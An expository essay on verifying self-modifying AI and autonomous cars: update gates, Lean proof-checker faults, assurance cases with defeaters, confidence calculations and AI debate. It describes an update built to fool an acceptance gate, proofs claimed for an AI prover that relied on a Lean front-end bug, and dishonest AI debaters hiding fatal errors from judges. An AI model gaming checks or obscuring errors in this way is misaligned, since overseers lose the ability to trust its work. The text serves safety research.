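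Most AI systems that modify themselves today use tests or automated reviewers rather than proofs. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show that self-reference limits these methods too. They define a gate as any program that always reaches a verdict on whether to accept a proposed update. Suppose some gate accepted every real improvement and nothing else, and the current agent fails a simple test. One can then write a candidate update that runs the gate on its own code, fails the test if the gate accepts it, and passes otherwise. The gate therefore either accepts an update that is no better or rejects a real improvement, so no such gate exists.

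A safety team can respond by no longer requiring the gate to accept every improvement. Rejecting this candidate sacrifices only an update that somebody designed around the gate's verdict. But the theorem gives no estimate of how many ordinary improvements a cautious gate would also reject.

Moser and colleagues prove that randomness doesn't help. No randomized gate can keep its chance of error to a third or less on every input, because a program could work through all the gate's possible coin tosses and calculate which verdict is more likely. Guarantees are possible if each test has a time limit and there are finitely many candidates, since a program can then test them all. But these guarantees concern the measured score, and Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which the measured score rises every time while the true score falls. It would therefore not be enough for a self-updating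 car to pass the same timed test before each update.

### What a Lean proof rests on

Moser and colleagues formalised their three main theorems in Lean. People who rely on such proofs keep the part they must trust, the kernel, small and check it from outside, so they don't need Lean to show that its own proofs are right. The kernel rechecks proofs from search programs and language models, so mistakes in those tools should not matter. In practice, though, the kernel has accepted some results it should have rejected, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues document alongside their audit of benchmarks.

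Contradictions can enter Lean through its compiler, which turns Lean programs into machine code. Lean has an option that accepts the result of a compiled calculation as proof, so the kernel does not have to check the calculation. Anyone who uses this option also has to trust the compiler, and faults in compilation have led to proofs of False. Lean records this dependence as an axiom, and users can list the axioms behind any theorem.

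Another fault was in the front end, the part of Lean that processes what the user has written. In versions before 4.20.0, two problems in the same proof could together make Lean report success on a theorem the kernel had never checked. At least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this fault, and no contradiction had appeared to reveal it.

Lean's developers have fixed the front-end fault. The Lean community has also released comparator, a program that accepts only a conservative set of axioms and rejects risky shortcuts. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that comparator leaves some problems unaddressed, including faults like the one in the front end, so they also recommend using a corrected version of Lean and inspecting the list of axioms.

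The kernel may have bugs, so an independent checker is useful. Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a separate implementation of the kernel, written in Lean, and part of the project is to prove in Lean that this implementation follows the rules of Lean's logic. Gödel's theorem does not rule out such a proof, because the proof would show only that the program accepts nothing the rules forbid. It would not show that the rules never lead to a contradiction, which Lean cannot prove if it is consistent.

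Carneiro had earlier shown that Lean's logic is consistent if set theory, with some added assumptions about very large infinite sets, is consistent. Mathematicians trust set theory largely because long use has not produced a contradiction. Even a complete proof that Lean4Lean is correct would need some checker to accept it and a compiler to turn the program into machine code. Running the same proof through a checker written in another language reduces the dependence on Lean's compiler, but the new checker depends on its own compiler and on hardware that may fail.

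The car's engineers therefore have to include the checker, its version and the axioms it used among the premises of their safety argument. If somebody later finds a fault in that version, the engineers can identify the affected proofs and check them again.

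## How do assurance cases deal with evidence against a claim?

An assurance case records the premises of a safety argument, such as the version of a proof checker, and the claims they support. It also needs a place for evidence against those claims, such as a log entry showing an event that a proof had ruled out.

### Claims, argument steps and evidence

In the 1970s, structured safety cases began to require an argument for how a system's design and tests together make it safe (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020, *Assurance 2.0*). In the 1990s, engineers started to organise this argument as a tree, in which argument steps connect the top-level claim to the narrower claims and evidence below it.

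A small case about the stop sign might look like this:

- Claim C: the car's network answers "stop" on every image within ε of the reference image x₀.
- First subclaim: the network N answers "stop" on all those images. The evidence is the verifier's proof.
- Second subclaim: the car runs N. The evidence is the deployment record.
- Side claim: rounding in the car's processor does not change any of these labels.

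A side claim states a condition that the argument step needs. Here, the two subclaims would not imply C without it. A case can also contain claims that the team accepts without further support, as long as the team explains why. These claims are called assumptions in assurance cases, but they would count as premises in a proof because nobody discharges them later.

The two main notations for assurance cases are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE). GSN calls a claim a goal and an argument step a strategy. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) explains that the notations also differ in what an argument step must do. In CAE, the step has to justify why the subclaims are enough to establish the claim above them. A GSN strategy only describes how the argument proceeds, for example hazard by hazard, and authors often leave it out. That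 makes a diagram easier to read, but a critic who doubts that the subclaims are enough has no written justification to examine.

### Kinds of defeater

Both of Pollock's kinds of defeater occur in this case. The log entry in which the car answered "go" is a rebutting defeater, because it supports the opposite of C. A newly discovered bug in the verifier is an undercutting defeater, because it breaks the link between the proof and the first subclaim, though N may still answer "stop" on all the images. Rushby adds a third kind from later writers, the undermining defeater, which casts doubt on the evidence or subclaims themselves. For example, a deployment record could be challenged because someone filled it in from memory.

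Rushby illustrates defeaters with the argument that Socrates is mortal because he is a man and all men are mortal. A reviewer who owns a CD called "The Immortal James Brown" objects that not all men are mortal. This is a rebutting defeater, and the author can defeat it by pointing out that James Brown is dead. A reviewer who asks whether Socrates was a real person raises an undermining defeater.

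The labels vary between authors. Bloomfield and Rushby, for instance, also call it undercutting when a team has done too few tests. The distinction still matters because a rebutting defeater may mean that the car is dangerous, while an undercutting one may require only better evidence.

### From a doubt to a defeater

Assurance 2.0 is a method for building and challenging assurance cases. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, set out how it handles objections:

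1. Record the doubt. Anyone who suspects a problem attaches a note to the claim, argument step or piece of evidence in question. The note can be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here".
2. Sharpen it. The team looks into the doubt and either dismisses it or turns it into a defeater with a more specific claim, such as "the justification for this step is inadequate".
3. Build a subcase. The defeater gets its own argument and evidence, which either confirm or refute it.
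4. Respond. If the subcase refutes the defeater, the original case stands. If the subcase confirms it, the team changes the case and possibly the system, for example by adding a monitor that detects the dangerous condition while the car is driving. The team can also accept a sufficiently minor flaw as a residual risk, with a written justification.

The team can keep a refuted defeater in the case as a comment, so that later reviewers with the same doubt can see the answer. This is harder after a repair, because the comment then describes a flaw the case no longer has. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest explaining the original problem and its solution in the comment, or rewriting the subcase to show why the defeater fails against the new version.

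When evidence conflicts with a claim, Assurance 2.0 only identifies the disputed parts of the case, whereas theories of defeasible reasoning are usually meant to work out what one may conclude while the conflict lasts. Assurance 2.0 leaves this out because the team is expected to resolve the conflict before anyone relies on the case. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) allows unrefuted defeaters in a finished case only if they are accepted as residual risks.

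### What happens to the claim in the meantime?

Each claim has one of three statuses: true, false or unsupported. A claim is true if all its subclaims and side claims are true. A defeater can override this:

| Status of the defeater | Status of the claim it challenges |
|---|---|
| False | The same as if the defeater were absent |
| Unsupported | Unsupported |
| True | Unsupported |

A doubt that nobody has investigated counts as an unsupported defeater, which is enough to suspend a claim. Claims that depend on the suspended one lose their support too, so one open doubt about the deployment record leaves the top-level claim unsupported. The competition for neural network verifiers instead puts the burden of proof on whoever doubts the claim, but suspending the claim is the better default for a car that will drive on public roads.

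A true defeater makes the claim unsupported rather than false, because it may only be a reason for doubt. For example, a bug in the verifier does not show that N mislabels anything. Similarly, a false subclaim does not make the claim above it false. If the car runs a network other than N, that network may also output "stop" on every image, so inferring that C is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

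An exact defeater is the precise negation of the claim it challenges, so the claim is false if the defeater is true and true if the defeater is false. Software cannot easily recognise the negation of an English sentence, so the user has to mark a defeater as exact.

These rules also determine what happens when a defeater is defeated. Bloomfield and colleagues first describe any well-supported objection to a defeater as refuting it, but their detailed rules are stricter. An ordinary objection only makes the defeater unsupported, and an unsupported defeater still suspends the original claim. To restore the claim, the team has to show that the defeater is false. This seems right, because a reason to doubt a defeater doesn't show that it is false.

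One example is an assurance case for the claim that a newly installed electric light is in order. The case rests on the bulb, switch and wiring all being in order. A defeater, or objection, is that any of the three might soon fail. Evidence that the bulb is a long-lasting LED refutes this objection for the bulb. But nobody has investigated the switch or the wiring, so the defeater and the claim both remain unsupported.

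The rules give accepted residual risks the status "false" so that they no longer block the claims above, although nobody has shown that they are false. A reader who sees that the top-level claim is "true" therefore also needs to read the list of residual risks. The rules had not been fully implemented when Bloomfield and colleagues published them, since Clarissa/ASCE, the software for Assurance 2.0, could not yet reason about false claims.

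### The "go" log as a defeater

Suppose an engineer attaches this defeater to claim C: "The image x lies within ε of x₀, and the car's network answered 'go' on x." Its subcase consists of the distance measurement and the log. If both are right, the defeater is true, and the case now contains plausible arguments for two incompatible claims. In a classical proof, this would lead to explosion, where every statement becomes provable. In an assurance case, it only leaves C and everything that depends on C unsupported.

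The team then investigates, and might find any of the following:

| Finding | Defeater | Claim C | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| x lies outside ε | False | True | Keep the case and the defeater as a comment |
| The log's clock ran late, and the correct entry for x is "stop" | False | True | Repair the clock |
| The log's clock ran late, and the correct entry is lost | Unsupported | Unsupported | Run the car's network on x again |
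| The defeater is right, and the car runs another network | True | Unsupported | Install N and check its answer on x |
| The defeater is right, and the verifier reported a false proof | True | Unsupported | Retrain the network or narrow the claim |

The two findings about a late clock show why the strict rule is useful. A faulty log is a good reason to doubt its record that the network answered "go", but the network may still have given that answer.

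If x turns out to lie outside ε, the log entry does not refute C, but the team should attach it to a broader claim, such as "the car reads stop signs reliably". Otherwise, somebody could correctly close the defeater without addressing the danger.

C has the same status in the last three rows of the table, but each row calls for a different response, and the software cannot choose among these responses. Bloomfield and colleagues say that calculation cannot determine which part of a disputed case to change. The engineers who investigate the log decide which statement to withdraw and whether an objection is relevant to a claim. Evaluators, who may work for a regulator, then decide whether to accept the revised case and its residual risks. The engineers usually want their case to succeed, so it helps if the evaluators can read the defeater and its subcase as well as the conclusion.

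GSN has a similar extension for challenges. It leaves even a challenge's effect on other claims to expert judgement, and it has no separate status for a claim that is merely unsupported.

### Arguing by elimination

Some engineers prefer to start with the objections. In eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed from an idea of Francis Bacon's, the team lists the reasons why the system might be unsafe and tries to refute them one by one.

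In Assurance 2.0, a case can support a claim by refuting an exact defeater near the top of the case. If the claim is that a light is in order, the defeater is "the light is faulty", and the possible reasons are a faulty bulb, switch or wiring. Refuting the defeater establishes the claim. The argument is a classical reductio, except that its steps may be defeasible.

The main practical concern is that the list of reasons may be incomplete. Anyone who refutes "the light is faulty" by refuting three reasons for it assumes that there is no fourth, such as the power company cutting off the street. The published rules do not make this assumption automatically. If all the listed reasons are false, the claim is unsupported but not refuted, and to refute it the team has to argue separately that the list is complete.

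A positive case also needs a complete list, because it has to establish that the bulb, switch and wiring are the only parts that matter. The main advantage of elimination is therefore psychological. People who build a case for a system tend to look for evidence in its favour (confirmation bias), and listing possible failures prompts them to look for evidence against it. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend positive cases with defeaters attached, but report that others have used eliminative argumentation successfully on real systems. One use was a case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, from its own beams.

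### Can the search for doubts end?

Under Assurance 2.0, confidence in a finished case should be indefeasible, which means that the team cannot imagine any new information that would change its mind. Rushby takes this criterion from philosophers' work on knowledge. In an example from Bertrand Russell, Alice sees a clock showing two o'clock and believes that this is the time. She is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, yet most people would hesitate to call it knowledge. An engineer would say that Alice should have considered whether the clock was working.

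A team can't list failures it hasn't thought of, and any search for them has to stop somewhere. Rushby accepts this objection in principle, but replies that the team can explicitly claim that its search was complete. Suppose a case argues that the car is safe because the team has dealt with every hazard. The team adds a side claim that its list of hazards is complete, supported by evidence about who searched, what method they used and how well that method has worked before. A reviewer can then challenge this evidence.

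The reply shows how to manage the doubt but does not remove it. If a hazard is missing from the list, the argument is still valid, but the claim that the list is complete is false. The team gains a specific statement that someone has to defend. Rushby contrasts this with an argument whose subclaims merely "strongly suggest" the conclusion, where a missing hazard can go unnoticed because nobody claimed the list was complete.

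He also separates two kinds of incomplete evidence. Tests never cover every situation, but a team can treat this as a matter of degree because it can run more of them. If the tested software is not the software in the car, however, more tests don't help. The indefeasibility criterion requires the team to eliminate faults of this second kind, but only to keep the first kind within acceptable limits.

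Handling objections could also take too much work, because reviewers might raise endless far-fetched ones and developers might fill a case with material to forestall them. Rushby expects the problem to shrink as the case matures, because the written record will already answer most new objections. That is plausible for aircraft, where engineers have decades of experience and make conservative choices to keep behaviour predictable. He acknowledges that self-driving cars are harder, since their software may be opaque and other road users may do unexpected things. For such systems he suggests gathering and evaluating some of the evidence while they operate. A stop-sign log would be an example, but it would only become available after the car is on the road.

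### Checking a case by logic programming

Because the rules for statuses are mechanical, a program can apply them. Clarissa/ASCE can export a case to s(CASP), a system for answer set programming, which is a way of writing a problem as logical rules that a computer can solve. Claim C becomes a rule of this form:

C holds if the first subclaim, the second subclaim and the side claim hold, and the defeater is false.

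The language has two kinds of negation. Under weak negation, "not D" holds as long as nobody has proved D, while strict negation requires a proof that D is false. Bloomfield and colleagues use strict negation for defeaters, which are doubts about a claim. With weak negation, claim C would hold until somebody had proved defeater D, so an unresolved doubt would have no effect.

A program that treats each claim as a single unit would not detect that "the car always stops" contradicts "the car sometimes drives on". To find such conflicts, it needs the content of the claims in a formal language. Bloomfield and Rushby say that language models can translate the claims and that answer set programming can then check the result for consistency.

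Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, tested how well such a translation works. He had Gemini Pro, a Google model, reduce each of 285 claims from real safety cases to a subject, a verb and an object, then turn the result back into English for comparison with the original.

| Result | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct match | 101 | 35% |
| Small differences, same meaning | 148 | 52% |
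| Meaning changed or lost | 36 | 13% |

Most of the losses involved qualifiers and context. In one claim, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities". If a translation drops the conditions from "the brakes hold on dry roads" and "the brakes do not hold on ice", a solver checking consistency will report a contradiction that the case does not contain. The comparison can also miss an error if the model misreads a claim and then translates its misreading back faithfully, because the English may look close enough to pass. A team should therefore check a reported conflict against the original wording before it withdraws anything.

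### Language models that propose defeaters

Finding defeaters takes experienced engineers a lot of time, and several groups have tried to speed it up with language models. *CoDefeater* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 could identify defeaters in two real case studies without being shown any examples.

In a larger experiment with eliminative argumentation, Viger and his colleagues used a language model to generate 171 defeaters for two existing assurance cases, one about a car's adaptive cruise control and the other about the protection system at CERN (Viger 2025, *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*). Reviewers then assessed the defeaters. A useful defeater had to state what the problem was, where in the case it arose and why it mattered. About 52% gave concrete information on all three, and about 5% were beyond repair because they were irrelevant or incoherent.

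Eight practitioners also used the method while developing cases, and added about 32% of the generated defeaters to them. Roughly 23% of the defeaters in this study came only from people and 30% only from the model.

Viger argues that using language models to suggest defeaters is fairly safe, because a made-up defeater creates false doubt rather than false confidence. That is true of any single defeater, but a long list can still create false confidence if engineers assume it is complete. Bloomfield warns that generated lists can swamp the important issues and replace people's own thinking. He asked ChatGPT and Gemini for defeaters to a case based on a project report. Neither found the defeater he judged most important, though both found the general class it belonged to.

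Bloomfield also tried to estimate how many defeaters both models had missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and tagging some, then checking how many of a second catch have tags. If the two catches contain n₁ and n₂ fish, and m fish are in both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Two lists of 40 defeaters with 20 in common would give an estimate of 80 in all. From an overall list of 40, Bloomfield estimated a total of about 70. He calls the calculation speculative, and the estimate is probably too low. The formula assumes that the two lists are independent, but models with similar training data tend to produce the same defeaters, which raises the overlap m and lowers the estimate N. The formula also cannot estimate how many defeaters neither model could find.

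People don't agree well on which LLM-generated defeaters are good. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) used Cohen's kappa to measure the agreement between two reviewers' scores from the experiment that Viger describes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | CERN |
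|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where it arises | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

For cruise control, the reviewers gave the same score for "why it matters" to 42 of 75 defeaters (56%). Chance would produce slightly more agreement, because both reviewers gave most defeaters the top score. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is harsh when scores are this uneven, but the reviewers still gave different scores to the other 33 defeaters.

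Rohlinger and colleagues propose to replace this manual scoring with an automatic classifier, which reached an average F1 score of 0.84. They trained it on defeaters the two reviewers had agreed on, which are probably easier to judge. A classifier can make the scores more consistent, but its standard for a good defeater comes from the same two reviewers. A better test would be whether the defeaters it scores highest lead engineers to find real faults.

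### Defeater Cards

Even a good defeater is of little use if nobody can reconstruct it later. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for recording defeaters. They reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for good documentation, and arranged the form around six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how. The form records the affected claim, the source of the objection, its severity, the expertise of the people who raised it, and the conditions in which it applies, along with any response and its remaining risks.

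One of the two worked examples concerns a small drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight. The claim is that the drone reliably detects nearby aircraft and other hazards because it combines several sensors. According to the defeater's card, the sensors can disagree in glare or partial cloud, which makes the drone switch back and forth between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The proposed remedy is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun. The card lists the defeater as "open" because some drones cannot do this and a risk of missed aircraft remains.

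The detail lets a reviewer question the defeater as well as the claim. For example, the card records that the drone reacted more than 1.5 seconds late on two of eight test flights and that this broke a two-second limit. A delay of 1.6 seconds would not by itself exceed two seconds, so a reviewer would want the exact times. The remedy deals with glare, but it is not clear that it also deals with cloud. A one-line defeater such as "unless the sensors disagree" would have hidden both questions.

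Gohar and colleagues have published twelve more cards from seven systems. They have not yet tested whether the cards help engineers or reviewers, and filling them in takes time. The researchers also warn of "defeater hacking", in which developers record many minor defeaters and leave out the serious ones to make a case look robust. A card shows only the defeaters that someone recorded, so an evaluator still has to look for others independently.

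## What changes when a safety argument is not a proof?

In Assurance 2.0, an open defeater makes a claim unsupported, however slight the doubt. This shows a team where work remains, but someone deciding whether a car may drive tomorrow also needs to know how much the doubt matters.

### Nothing to retract

Suppose a fleet operator concludes that a car is safe because it passed its inspection and 95% of the cars that pass are safe. Then a brake monitor raises an alarm. The conclusion has lost support, as in Chisholm's example of the red light, but both premises are still true, so the operator has no false premise to withdraw.

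AGM revision does not help here. A safe car can raise a false alarm, so the alarm does not contradict the operator's beliefs. An operator following AGM would add the alarm to those beliefs and keep "the car is safe".

Probability does better. Suppose the alarm sounds in 2% of safe cars and 60% of unsafe ones. Of every 1,000 cars that pass, 950 are safe and 50 are not, so the alarm sounds in 19 safe cars and 30 unsafe ones. Bayes' theorem puts this in one line:

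P(safe | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.6) = 0.019 / 0.049 ≈ 0.39

The alarm lowers the operator's confidence from 95% to about 39%, although nothing has been contradicted. Without an alarm, confidence would have risen to about 98%. A second alarm would lower it to about 2% if false alarms happen independently, but if they come from a dirty sensor, a second alarm from the same sensor would barely change it.

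Whether 39% is low enough to stop the car depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let L be the loss from letting an unsafe car drive and c the loss from stopping a safe one. Driving is better when P(safe) exceeds L / (L + c). If L is nine times c, the threshold is 90%, so the car should drive before the alarm and stop after it. If L is 99 times c, the threshold is 99%, and the operator should not have let the car drive based on the inspection alone.

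The calculation also needs a starting figure, which in practice has to come from an argument. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) shows how much the result depends on that figure. Airliners are allowed at most about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Without other information, n hours of failure-free testing give only about a 50% chance of another n hours without failure, so testing alone would take about 115,000 years. But if engineers are already 95% confident that the software has no critical faults, n hours without failure make it likely that the next 10 × n hours will also be free of critical failures.

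Even after a failed test, a claim may be more likely true than false. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) models software that is about 98.5% likely to be correct before testing. The test oracle, which decides whether each output is right, may be faulty. After a failed test, the software is still 59% likely to be correct, because a faulty oracle is the more likely explanation. If the team first makes sure that the specification is easy to test, a faulty oracle becomes less likely, and the probability that the software is correct after a failed test is only 36%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a team should check its tests before relying on them to reject a claim.

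### A hundred good premises

If a safety argument has 100 independent premises, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A reader can therefore reasonably accept each premise and still doubt that they are all true.

Yet the 100 premises and the statement "at least one of these is false" cannot all be true. David Makinson, one of the founders of AGM, described this situation in 1965 as the paradox of the preface. An author has checked and believes every statement in a book, but also writes in the preface that the book no doubt contains mistakes. Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, is similar. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket is 99% likely to lose, so one might accept, for each ticket, that it will lose, while knowing that one will win.

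Both paradoxes rely on the rule that anyone who accepts A and accepts B must also accept "A and B". Proofs use this rule, and AGM builds it into belief sets. The rule does no harm when the premises are certain. When they are only probable, each use can add a little doubt, and after a hundred uses the conclusion may be more likely false than true.

The team can remove the contradiction by withdrawing any one premise, but it would lose a statement that was almost certainly right, and the other 99 would still have only about a 37% chance of all being true.

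On average one of the 100 premises is false, whether or not they are independent, but the chance that all are true depends on how they are related. In the lottery exactly one statement is always false, so that chance is zero. If the premises can only be false together, because of a single shared mistake, it is 99%. A team that knows only each premise's probability can't rule out any value from zero to 99%.

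If a safety argument has 100 independent premises and the team is 99% confident in each, the chance that all of them hold is about 37%. The car may well be safe even if one premise is false, for example because someone copied a date wrongly, but the argument would no longer establish that it is. To be 99% confident that all 100 premises hold, the team would need about 99.99% confidence in each, which few kinds of evidence can provide. It is usually more practical to arrange the argument so that the conclusion is still supported if a premise fails, for example by supporting the important claims in two independent ways. A reviewer who objects that "something in here must be wrong" is probably right, but hasn't identified anything the team can fix.

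### Should every step be deductive?

Bloomfield and Rushby want the steps of an assurance case to be deductive even though the premises are only plausible. This style is called Natural Language Deductivism, a name that others coined as a criticism and that Bloomfield and Rushby have adopted "with pride".

To turn the inspection argument into a deduction, the operator adds the premise "if this car passed its inspection, it is safe". If the brakes then turn out to be faulty, that premise is false and the operator has something to retract. So whether contrary evidence refutes a premise depends partly on how the argument is written. Adding the premise doesn't reduce the doubt, because the 5% doubt about the step from inspection to safety is now doubt about the premise. But it does give reviewers a specific statement to challenge, as does Rushby's side claim that a hazard list is complete.

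In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) first decide whether an assurance case is sound, which is a yes-or-no judgment about its logic and premises. They calculate probabilities only for cases that pass.

Patrick Graydon, a researcher at NASA's Langley Research Center, doubts that formal assurance arguments help, and his view has some merit. As Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, checking that an Assurance 2.0 argument is valid means checking the shape of a diagram. Everything must be connected, with one claim at the top and only evidence or declared assumptions at the bottom. Difficult reasoning, such as verifying an algorithm, is done elsewhere and enters the case as evidence. This kind of check will rarely find a dangerous mistake by itself. If the method finds more faults than a looser one, it will be because writing down the missing premises makes people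 think about them, and only a comparison of real reviews could establish that.

### Can a formula measure confidence?

Many researchers have proposed formulas that calculate confidence in the top claim from confidence in each piece of evidence. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such techniques. They reproduced each proposal's own example where they could, then altered it to see whether the result still made sense. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. Of the other three, two had no worked example to reproduce, and one had an example that did not suit the test.

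One of the nine techniques uses Dempster–Shafer theory, which measures the support for and against a claim separately and treats the remainder as uncertainty. To test it, Graydon and Holloway varied the evidence in an argument that engineers have dealt with 21 hazards.

| Version of the argument | Calculated support for safety |
|---|---|
| Fairly good evidence for every hazard | 0.801 |
| The same, plus operating records that count strongly against safety | 0.777 |
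| Evidence for one hazard turns out to be bad | 0.765 |
| The same bad evidence, with 19 of the other hazards listed as one | 0.079 |

Bad evidence about one hazard hardly changes the result, because good evidence about the others hides it. But an unmanaged hazard can still kill people, however well the engineers have managed the others. The last row is just as odd, since the car and the evidence are the same as in the row above and only the list is shorter.

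Doubt about whether the hazard list was complete barely affected the result of another technique. It gave 90% confidence that the system was safe when confidence in the list was 99.9%, and 86% when confidence in the list was 0.1%.

Positive evidence for the techniques was thin. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged sample arguments on a five-point scale. The technique's results differed from the students' judgements by roughly one point, about as much as the students' judgements varied when they repeated them. That is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same data to set the technique's parameters. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence, and the other eight were neutral. Graydon and Holloway point out that nobody knows whether such experts can judge this accurately.

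Bloomfield and Rushby have since stopped using their earlier formulas as a general method. These multiplied the confidence in all the subclaims, or added up the doubts, so a large case always got a very low score regardless of its argument. In their 2025 method, the formula depends on how the subclaims support the claim above them. They illustrate the choices with three subclaims that have 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

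| How the subclaims support the claim | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| All are needed, and their relation is unknown | at least 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | 76% |
| Each covers an equal share of the risk | 85% |
| The strongest covers everything the others do | 90% |
| Each is an independent way to show the same thing | 99.7% |

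(The third row also uses figures for how likely each subclaim is once the earlier ones hold.)

Bloomfield and Rushby say that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples don't affect the new method. This seems right for two of the problems. Suppose there are 20 equally risky hazards, with 80% confidence about 19 of them and 5% about the last. Weighting each hazard by its share of the risk gives 76%, and merging the 19 into one hazard doesn't change this, provided the assessor also adds up their weights. Doubts about whether the list is complete also count fully now, because the method multiplies the result by the confidence in the side claim that it is complete.

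But the formula alone still hides the bad evidence, since 76% is only slightly below the 80% it would give if the evidence for all 20 hazards were good. The earlier soundness check protects the user, because a case with such a hazard should fail it. People who copied the formula without the check would have the same problem again.

One of the method's own examples is also doubtful. A team is 95% confident from testing that a program has no unreachable code, and 90% confident from static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it. If the two sources of evidence are independent, only 0.5% doubt remains. The team is 90% confident that they are independent enough, so the method multiplies 99.5% by 90% and gets 89.5%. This is less than the 95% from testing alone, although adding static analysis cannot make the tests worse. If static analysis adds nothing in the cases where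 independence fails, the result should be about 99%.

Both supporters and critics of using numbers can point to disasters. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, a misunderstanding that a number would have prevented. They also recall the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on calculated risks while engineers worried about seals in cold weather. They recommend numbers mainly for comparing options, such as estimating how much confidence a less critical system would lose if the team saved money on testing. This modest use is easier to defend than accepting a system because its score is high. Before accepting a system on that basis, Graydon and Holloway would want evidence that different assessors get similar scores for the same argument and that systems with higher scores have fewer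 accidents.

### Faults that nobody can find

A team that knows one of its premises is false can usually find it by checking the suspect premises one by one. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported a kind of argument for which this is not feasible. The paper studies AI debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. One system breaks its answer into smaller claims. Its opponent picks a claim to dispute, the first system breaks that claim down in turn, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for a person to judge. If the answer is wrong, at least one of the claims under it must be wrong too, and the opponent is supposed to pick a wrong claim at each step.

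Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument and had no remedy for it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an example about factoring. Let x be the product of two very large primes. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, splits the numbers between 1 and x into, say, ten ranges, and makes a separate claim for each range that it contains no factor of x. Both debaters can quickly check with the Miller–Rabin test that x is not prime, so they know at least one of the ten claims is false. To find out which, they would have to factor x, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. The opponent has to guess, and will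 probably dispute a claim that is true.

The judge can't side with a debater just for saying that there is a mistake somewhere. As the preface paradox shows, one can reasonably say that about almost any long argument, including many that are correct.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose different rules, under which the opponent never has to find the mistake:

1. The prover gives an answer and breaks it into subclaims.
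2. The estimator states how probable the subclaims are, separately and in combination.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover breaks that subclaim down, the estimator gives new probabilities, and this continues until a person judges the last piece.

The prover gains points when the estimator's figure is wrong in the direction the prover named, and loses points when it is wrong in the other direction. Between rounds, the estimator's old figure is compared with what its new ones imply. In the last round, the estimator's figure is compared with the person's judgement.

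Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and give no chance to all ten being true. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains very little from an error that neither side can find.

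An honest prover can win under these rules, assuming that it can answer every subclaim in its argument correctly and that the argument is stable. In a stable argument, small errors about the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε, where ρ should be small.

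Suppose two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all of its 100 premises has a ρ of 100, the highest possible for that many premises. If each premise has a 1% chance of error (ε), the limit ρ × ε is 100%, which the lottery reaches. Safety arguments that depend on every premise are therefore the hardest kind for this protocol.

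The protocol rejects false arguments, but it also rejects correct arguments that have no stable version. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it errs on the side of safety. The estimator can withstand a dishonest prover whether or not the argument is stable. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem. The error came from defining stability by conditional probabilities (how likely a subclaim is given others) instead of by the probability of each subclaim on its own. Three of the authors found and fixed it.

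The theorem's guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't certify any single safety argument. The theorem also proves only that a good strategy for the estimator exists and needs about as much computation as the prover's, not that training would find it. That computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a step, so each step can have only a few. The reward guaranteed to an honest prover also shrinks with every level of the argument. With ρ = 4 and five levels, it is 1/4,096, which may be too small to train on.

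### Estimates that allow for revision

Some mathematical arguments are meant to be open to revision. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, study what they call heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity whose value nobody can calculate or prove. These arguments rely mainly on a default rule. If nothing is known about how A and B are related, the probability of "A and B" is estimated as the probability of A times the probability of B, and the estimate is revised if a connection turns up.

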